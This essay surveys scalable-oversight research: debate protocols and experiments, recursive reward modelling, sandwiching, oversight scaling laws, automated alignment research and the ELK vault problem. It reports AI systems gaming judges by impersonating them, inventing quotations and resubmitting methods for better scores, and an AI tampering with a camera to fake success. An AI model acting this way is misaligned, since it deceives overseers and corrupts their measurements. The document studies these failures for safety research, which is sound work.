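Few people seem to work on iterated amplification under that name any more. By 2022 Christiano had turned to eliciting latent knowledge, and Ought to process-based supervision. Parts of the idea survive in recursive reward modelling and in debate, which searches the same tree of subquestions with less work.

Many current AI products look like a single round of amplification. A lead model splits up a programming or research task, gives the parts to copies of itself and combines the results. These products show that splitting tasks can be useful in practice, which was less obvious in 2018. But Christiano's safety argument depends on how the copies got their goals. In his plan, they learn from a person and a team of earlier copies that she has reason to trust, and a stronger overseer checks each new model before it becomes an assistant.

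Multi-agent systems don't get this protection just by dividing up the work. If developers trained the underlying model on outcomes, as they do with many reasoning models, its copies may share any habit it learned of gaming measurements. When the lead model also chooses the subquestions, a person's judgment no longer determines what the system investigates. The police commissioner could read the messages between the copies and trace a claim to its source, as readers could with the book summaries. That would help her find mistakes, but if developers had trained the model to reduce burglary reports, the copies might still be looking for ways to reduce reports rather than burglaries.

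## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. In the police commissioner's case, one AI system recommends a policy, another attacks the recommendation, and the commissioner settles the narrow point on which they end up disagreeing. Debate needs far fewer checks than iterated amplification, in which the commissioner's assistants work through a whole tree of subquestions, because it rewards an opponent for finding the weak point.

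### The game

Two AI systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the system that said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. Developers train a model by having copies of it play each other many times, as they do with Go programs. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate before a commissioner. Alice recommends Policy A (discourage reporting) because it cuts burglary reports by 2,000. Bob recommends Policy B (prevent burglaries) and argues that A works by making the reporting form so long that victims give up. If Alice denies this, Bob can show some abandoned forms to the commissioner, who can read them without studying either plan as a whole. A model that plays this game often enough should learn to recommend B at the start, since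 any opponent can beat A by explaining how it works.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. They also require that a debater cannot fake the evidence it reveals. Two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. If Policy C's falsified household survey is the only record of burglaries, Bob has no evidence to show the commissioner.

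### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program $H$ to estimate how much debate could widen the range of questions a judge can answer. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. It can answer some questions alone, and more if one AI system proposes a solution that the program only has to check. A sudoku, for example, is hard to fill in but easy to check.

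Debate adds an opponent. With one statement each, Alice wins on question $q$ if she can make a statement $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$:

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

Each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in the class PSPACE. A computer could answer these questions with polynomial memory, even if it needed exponential time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. A novice can't work that out, but can count the score after two perfect players finish the game.

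The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is always right about the simple question at the end. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should be about learning, because a judge's ability to certify an answer does not provide a training process that teaches a model to find it.

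### One false step in 1,024

Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. Suppose Alice defends Policy A with a calculation of 1,024 steps, and step 700 is wrong. She states her result after step 512. Bob accepts it, so the error must be in steps 513 to 1,024. She then states her result after step 768, and Bob says it is wrong, which leaves steps 513 to 768. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, and since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, only step 700 remains after ten rounds. The commissioner checks that step and rules against Alice. A calculation of about a million steps would take twenty rounds.

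Bob needs to know in every round which half contains the error. If he can't tell and chooses at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at step 700. If he ends at any other step, the commissioner will inspect a sound step and probably rule for Alice.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules. For example, they used cross-examination to prevent a dishonest debater from using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it had meant. But they also found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for this, and thought it might be an important limit on iterated amplification as well.

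Alice doesn't need to know where the error is either. Suppose she splits her case for Policy A into 1,024 statistical claims, each hard even for an AI system to check. Bob knows that her conclusion is false, because insurers received as many burglary claims as before, but he can't tell which of her 1,024 claims is the false one. If the commissioner inspects one at random, it will be sound 99.9% of the time, and if she inspects ten, all of them will be sound about 99% of the time.

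The judge also can't let Bob win just for saying that there must be an error somewhere, because he could say the same about every long, true argument. As a result, lying is easier than refuting the lie. The problem arose in the tests without anyone looking for it, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes that as a sign that trained systems may drift towards it.

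### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and others proposed the first fix, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. One debater must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The other picks a step, and the judge checks it. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with exponentially more.

The drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short in terms that an AI system can check, yet far too long for the system to write out in terms that a person can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare requiring such an argument to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

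### Putting probabilities on the steps

Prover–estimator debate, from 2025, goes back to splitting up the argument but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

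In the example, Bob gives each of the 1,024 claims a probability of 99.9%, which implies there is probably an error somewhere. To win, Alice has to point to a claim he is mistaken about. She can't do this reliably if she doesn't know where the error is, so an obfuscated argument now counts against the debater who made it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument made of parts it can solve. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does.

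Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose that Alice is honest, that all 1,024 of her claims are true, and that her conclusion needs every one. If Bob still says 99.9% for each and treats errors as independent, the conclusion has a probability of only

$$0.999^{1024} \approx 0.36$$

Alice can hardly show that 99.9% is unreasonable for any single claim, so she loses even though her argument is true. She needs a more robust argument, such as one based on several independent records that all show a fall in burglaries. Some true conclusions may have no such argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because it makes the system less useful but not less safe. They also think people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many fuzzy judgments, which seems reasonable for burglary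 policy but less so for a mathematical proof.

The paper's latest version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### Checking a sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim to debate next or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

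One example is a claim that people should believe if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers on whether better locks prevent burglaries, and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If she is wrong about the majority, then at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error by checking one of the 66 at random. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can object that this argument is too sensitive to a single error.

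The sensitivity $\rho$ is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers, which matches Bob's chance of 1 in 4. If the argument splits $d$ times, his chance of catching her in one debate is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three splits, that is 1 in 64, so Bob would have a 95% chance of catching her at least once in 190 debates. Searching the full tree, with 99 branches at each split, would mean checking 970,299 subclaims.

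Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgments as a black box that answers questions, so further progress will require assumptions about how people judge.

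Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that training models with prover–estimator debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that the small scale was not the only cause. But their model had only a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training. They ran at most 100 rounds and updated the prover in only one in five rounds. The result shows that the guarantee doesn't automatically hold in training, but it provides little evidence about how a capable model would do.

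### Experiments with hidden evidence

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by two debaters. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. A later extension, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, points out that the experiment compared debate only with random selection, and adds a comparison with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer.

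In later experiments, judges answered questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. Parrish and others (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and others (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people did the arguing, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and others (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that selecting the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. This was encouraging because more persuasive debaters could instead have become better at misleading the judge.

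Some of this work compared debate with a weak baseline. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that one AI judge had believed its consultant about 90% of the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), he, Samuel Arnesen and David Rein therefore trained a better-calibrated judge. They also trained debaters through self-play. Even with this judge, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

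Zachary Kenton and others tested debate in 2024 on mathematics, coding, logic and image questions, without hiding any information from the judge. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these questions and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. The advantage in the reading experiments also shrinks when the judge can see the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

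Debate should therefore help the commissioner most when Bob can show her something she hasn't seen, such as the abandoned forms. It is less clear that debate would help her choose between two statistical models when she already has all the data.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Compared with having the proposer defend its own solution, the critic improved that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

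In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect.

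A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about this work, objected that the method sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. The authors agreed that their setup wasn't adversarial. The critic could agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win, so it had little incentive to mislead the judge.

### People as judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges who were not experts in the subject. They wrote pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.

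| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but it looks larger than it is. With two statements to choose from, judges who started at 41.3% would have risen to 50% if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it could not have gained from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

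The AI judges knew much more at the start, and debate helped some of them and hurt others. When several similar AI judges deliberated together, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong answer. In more diverse groups, a minority with the wrong answer gave in more often. Developers who want to replace human judges with cheaper models can't assume that debate will work equally well for both.

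### Training models by debate

Most of these experiments applied debate to models that were already trained. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method, and researchers have only recently begun to test that use with capable models.

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics to play both proposer and critic before a weaker, 8-billion-parameter judge. The trained model's solutions became more accurate than those of a model trained without a critic, but less accurate than those of a model rewarded for correct answers.

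But the critic also learned to fool the judge by attacking every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer kept improving anyway, apparently because a good solution still did better than a bad one.

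*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with ordinary training with an AI judge. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One player, Alice, wrote a solution, and in the debate version a second player, Bob, wrote a short critique of it. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

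Without Bob, Alice soon learned to game the judge. She inserted comments pretending to be the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training she was doing this about 90% of the time. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers.

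The stability matters more than the two-point difference, because a developer working on a task with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. He was rewarded when Alice lost, and he learned to look for faults in everything, even when his instructions were to confirm correct solutions. When he could write as much as he liked, he won almost every debate through length alone. A word limit fixed this, but it may prevent him from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

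Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* approximated training with less compute by using best-of-$n$ sampling, keeping the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most successful critiques made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn along with Alice was no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia's main test covered only 28 questions, and selecting answers to one question at a time can't produce a trick that works on every question, such as pretending to be the judge.

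All of this work used problems with known answers so that researchers could measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may be much worse at telling a persuasive argument from a sound one on questions of value or policy. Training with debate was also slower than training without it, partly because only half of each batch of examples trained Alice.

### A safety case based on debate

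A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines one for a system that is not extremely superhuman and does alignment research inside the organization that deploys it.

Developers would train the system in a debate game that honest answers win, and would keep training it while it is in use. The system would still make some mistakes, so the safety argument applies only where a few mistakes are acceptable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes this as a reasonable assumption for internal research with good security. The argument would not cover decisions where a single mistake can do lasting harm, such as a city adopting a bad policing plan and keeping it for decades.

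In an online version of the sketch, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) wrote that debate still needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees about exploration. Exploration matters because a model might never try certain strategies during training, perhaps on purpose. If Bob never tries to expose a falsified survey, he never earns the reward for doing so, and training can't teach him to.

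Jacob Pfau explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that UK AISI wanted to break the safety case into problems that many researchers could work on in parallel. In its research agenda, AISI planned to conduct and fund theoretical work and to combine any guarantees with tests of models' behaviour and studies of their inner workings.

Researchers have since made progress on some of those problems, in part outside AISI. By July 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate since the 2018 paper and co-wrote the sketch, listed his affiliation as an organization called Resolution. Theorists at Google DeepMind and American universities have improved the protocols against obfuscated arguments, but only for arguments that are stable. On human input, Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Voudouris and others showed that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a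 judge's systematic errors, and suggested diverse juries as a remedy. The results from weighted voting give that idea some early support.

There is less evidence on exploration. Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers and then trained her as usual. She learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems, because that was the easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since the misbehaviour came from a prompt. A model that had learned in earlier training to avoid certain arguments might be much harder to correct, and they left that case to future work.

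## Recursive reward modelling and judging long-term consequences

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018 as a variant of iterated amplification. Each new model learns by trial and error to produce work that a person and her AI assistants rate highly, rather than copying their answers, so it can find solutions none of them would have thought of.

### Training the helpers

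Developers first use RLHF to train a helper, $A_1$, to do a small piece of evaluation that people can judge without assistance. $A_1$ then helps people evaluate a second system, $A_2$, that does something harder. $A_2$ helps them evaluate $A_3$, and so on.

In one example from Leike and colleagues, the final system writes a fantasy novel. Without help, a person would have to read the whole book to rate it, so AI helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, even if they couldn't write a novel.

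In the burglary example, suppose the police commissioner wants to rate 300-page policing plans. She trains one helper to find out how many victims give up on the crime-report form, and another to compare crime reports with insurance claims. She can check both on small cases, for instance by reading twenty claims herself. She then rates whole plans using the helpers' findings, and her ratings train the system that writes the plans.

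The helpers have to evaluate everything she cares about. If none of them checks whether victims still trust the police, the planning system can sacrifice that trust for a small gain elsewhere without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system list the aspects to evaluate and another look for omissions.

The commissioner rates outcomes, so she doesn't need to know how to reach them. This allows surprising solutions, like AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol, that process-based supervision would probably rule out. But Policy C, which hides burglaries and falsifies the household survey, also gets a high rating unless a helper catches the forgery.

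### Is evaluating easier than doing?

The method assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one, and reviewers can often recognize good research that they could not have done.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If the commissioner asks whether burglaries will be lower in ten years, a system can answer "yes" instantly, but judging that answer is as hard as making the forecast. They reply that she can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. That works for many questions, but nobody could find the errors in the obfuscated arguments from the debate experiments, which were also explanations.

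The assumption also looks weak when someone hides a flaw on purpose. It might take a minute to alter one column of the household survey and weeks to discover the change. Delayed effects are another problem. Leike and colleagues give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, which may be simple even though its consequences take years to appear.

### AI critics

The first tests used the simplest kind of helper, a model that points out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize short summaries of stories and articles. Some people looked for flaws without help, and others also saw eight critiques from the model.

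People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In some summaries, the writers had planted a subtle error, and people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. They didn't seem to be accepting bad criticism, because the writers considered 71% of the assisted group's critiques valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted group.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize improved faster. The models could still often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and larger models did not clearly narrow this gap. OpenAI also noted that people don't find summaries hard to judge.

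OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported that evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". It sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer invented ones.

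### Checking non-experts against experts

A critic may help people find more flaws without making their final verdicts reliable. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this, called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the people supervising it but less than a group of experts. For example, people with no medical training could try to get sound medical advice from a model. Doctors would take no part until the end, when they would check the advice.

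In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story, with only five minutes to answer.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
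|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, even though the model was unreliable. Participants learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning, and some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation to check whether the model contradicted itself.

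The result is weaker as evidence about oversight. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, which an overseer of a more capable system could not expect. They also left out the strongest participant on each task, because that person already did better than the model. Participants were also overconfident. Answers given 99% confidence by their combined vote were right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on story questions.

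Neither Bowman and colleagues nor Saunders and colleagues used the improved judgments to train another system, so these experiments tested only the first half of a round of recursive reward modelling. Sandwiching is also becoming harder to arrange, because it needs topics where experts still know more than the model.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how large a gap oversight can bridge. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting past it. Each model received one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

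$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each system's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They modelled skill at a game as flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line with general ability, and levelling off once further ability no longer helps. The last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability.

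| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

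Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time.

These estimates already allow for intermediate systems, as in recursive reward modelling. Suppose a task favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and that skill rises one point for each point of general ability. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer has lost that advantage and wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate system, each overseer faces an opponent only 200 points more capable and wins 76% of the time. Both have to succeed, which gives

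$$0.76^2 \approx 0.58$$

With two intermediate systems, the chance of success falls to 56%, because there are more ways to fail. If the task favours neither side, one intermediate system reduces the chance from 9% to 6%. So intermediate systems seem worthwhile mainly for tasks on which the overseer starts with an advantage.

The percentages are rough and come from models that are now old. Engels and colleagues told the opponents to deceive, and a system that learned to deceive in training might behave differently. They also tested only single steps and multiplied the probabilities as though failures were independent. If every helper trusts the same falsified survey, their failures are not independent, and adding or removing a step won't matter much.

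### Consequences that take ten years

Helpers can speed up an evaluation, but the evaluator still has to wait just as long to see a plan's consequences. Suppose the city's system proposes Policy E, which pays for evening clubs for eight-year-olds so that fewer of them become burglars at eighteen. The system forecasts 1,000 fewer burglaries a year by 2036, but the commissioner has to rate the plan this week.

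| Evidence for Policy E | What she can check now or soon | What she still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: the clubs keep children away from older offenders | Whether children in a pilot scheme actually meet fewer of them | Whether this still affects them at eighteen |
| Past cases: burglaries fell in two cities with similar clubs | Whether the records are genuine, and whether the clubs failed elsewhere | Whether the clubs caused the fall and would work here |
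| Short-term forecast: 400 children will attend by March | The attendance in March | Whether someone who forecasts March well can forecast 2036 |

A debate would help most with the past cases. If the system left out a city where the clubs had failed, an opponent could find the records and show them to her.

Checking the mechanism can also be enough to reject a plan. The worst effect of Policy A (discourage reporting) might be that residents stop trusting the police over the next decade, but the commissioner doesn't have to predict that, because the abandoned forms already show that the policy hides burglaries. Choosing between Policy E and a subsidy for better locks is harder when both have a plausible mechanism and honest supporters, because two debaters could agree on every record and still disagree about what will matter in 2036.

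If the commissioner rewards the planning system according to a forecast, the forecast's errors become part of the reward. Suppose the system proposes 100 programmes, each of which would prevent 1,000 burglaries. The forecasts are right on average, but have random errors with a standard deviation of 300. The highest of the 100 forecasts will average about 1,750, so training will reward the system for about 750 burglaries that the programme would not prevent. With 10,000 proposals, the highest forecast would average about 2,150, although none of the programmes would be any better.

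Combining several independent forecasts would reduce these random errors but not the errors that the forecasters share. If researchers tend to publish studies of clubs that worked and not of clubs that failed, every forecaster who relies on those studies will overrate clubs. The planning system can then learn to propose whatever the forecasters overrate. The commissioner would soon notice the shortfall and correct the reward model if the goal were three months away, but with a ten-year goal she might train several generations of helpers before anyone noticed.

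She could train the forecasters on three-month questions or on old programmes with known results. Both would teach them something, but success on three-month questions may not carry over to ten-year ones, a problem Ngo and Christiano left unsettled. The forecasters may also have read how the old programmes turned out. Rewarding plans years later for their measured results would be slow, and it would bring back the incentive to falsify the survey. The commissioner can limit the damage by preferring plans she can test on a small scale and reverse, but that would not make the forecasts more accurate.

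### OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI announced its superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, in July 2023. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to help align more capable systems. The 2018 proposal had already used research as an example, with one system writing a paper and another helping people review it.

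The team also studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. Leike then joined Anthropic, which has published several studies of automated alignment research in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains models to reduce flattery, political bias and vulnerability to certain jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). In April, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) examined whether language models could help align their successors.

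### Anthropic's August 2026 study

The most extensive of these studies is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one problem at a time, such as deception, for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. The copies shared their results and tried again.

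A separate program tested each trained model on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the distance to a perfect score it had covered:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

For example, a model whose score rose from 0.6 to 0.9 closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They rejected methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one benchmark hidden for a final check.

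Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten problems. For all ten, the leading method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated researchers' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The automated researchers' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one. But starting them on a human idea gave no improvement, so they don't seem to have been short of ideas.

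In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best set of training examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the original plan, in which a trusted system helps align a stronger successor. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on an automated audit of ten known problems, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

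A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an automated researcher had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The monitor and the automated researchers were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed kinds of cheating that it wouldn't recognize in its own work. Chen and colleagues warn that their automated researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

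They chose these problems because benchmarks can measure progress on them, and contrast them with harder ones such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge. The study shows that AI systems can do useful alignment research when people already have a reasonable proxy for success. It provides much less evidence about whether AI systems could find a way for the commissioner to judge Policy E.

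### When nobody can grade the research

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Like Wentworth, they note that training on human approval selects for mistakes that reviewers miss. Automated researchers may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an automated researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

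Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose the commissioner starts out thinking there is an even chance that a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies each find evidence that makes its innocence twice as likely relative to its guilt. If the studies are independent, the odds of innocence become $2^{10}$ to 1, and the chance of guilt falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the studies are worthless if it is. The chance of guilt is then about

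$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.05$$

This is about fifty times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any of the ten studies.

Bowkis and colleagues say that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine evidence that is related like this. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, is a co-author. Their criticism also applies to Policy E, since ten studies of youth clubs could all have measured burglary by counting police reports. The researchers suggest testing new methods on finished research projects whose results the AI system has not seen, so that people can check whether its judgments were right.

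## Eliciting latent knowledge: when the sensors can be fooled

Suppose the police commissioner's only record of burglaries is the household survey that Policy C falsifies. Then neither a debate nor a team of AI assistants can show her what happened. But the AI system that planned the forgery may represent internally that the survey is false. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) look for ways to train such a system to tell her so.

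### Informed oversight

Christiano had earlier worked on a related problem, informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent, B, that rewards a weaker agent, A, for its work. If A can't foresee any errors in B's estimate of the work's quality, A gets the most reward by doing its best. This condition is hard to meet even when B is smarter than A, because A may know things about its own work that B doesn't.

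Suppose a junior analyst invents 3 of the 400 figures in a report. The client may be a much better statistician, but she would have to check the figures one by one to find the false ones, while the analyst already knows which they are. Arbital calls this problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and other methods that use reinforcement learning. ELK addresses a worse case, in which the system knows more than its overseer about the world in general.

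### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues set out the ELK problem in their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The owner can watch the vault through a camera.

The system contains a predictor, which takes the current video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to give the same ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video. A video of a thief leaving with the diamond gets a low rating. But the search may find a long, incomprehensible sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The predicted video would still look perfect and get a high rating, so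 the system would carry out those actions.

More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want to rely on them because the owner would be installing them to guard the diamond against her own security system, and a more capable system might fool those cameras too.

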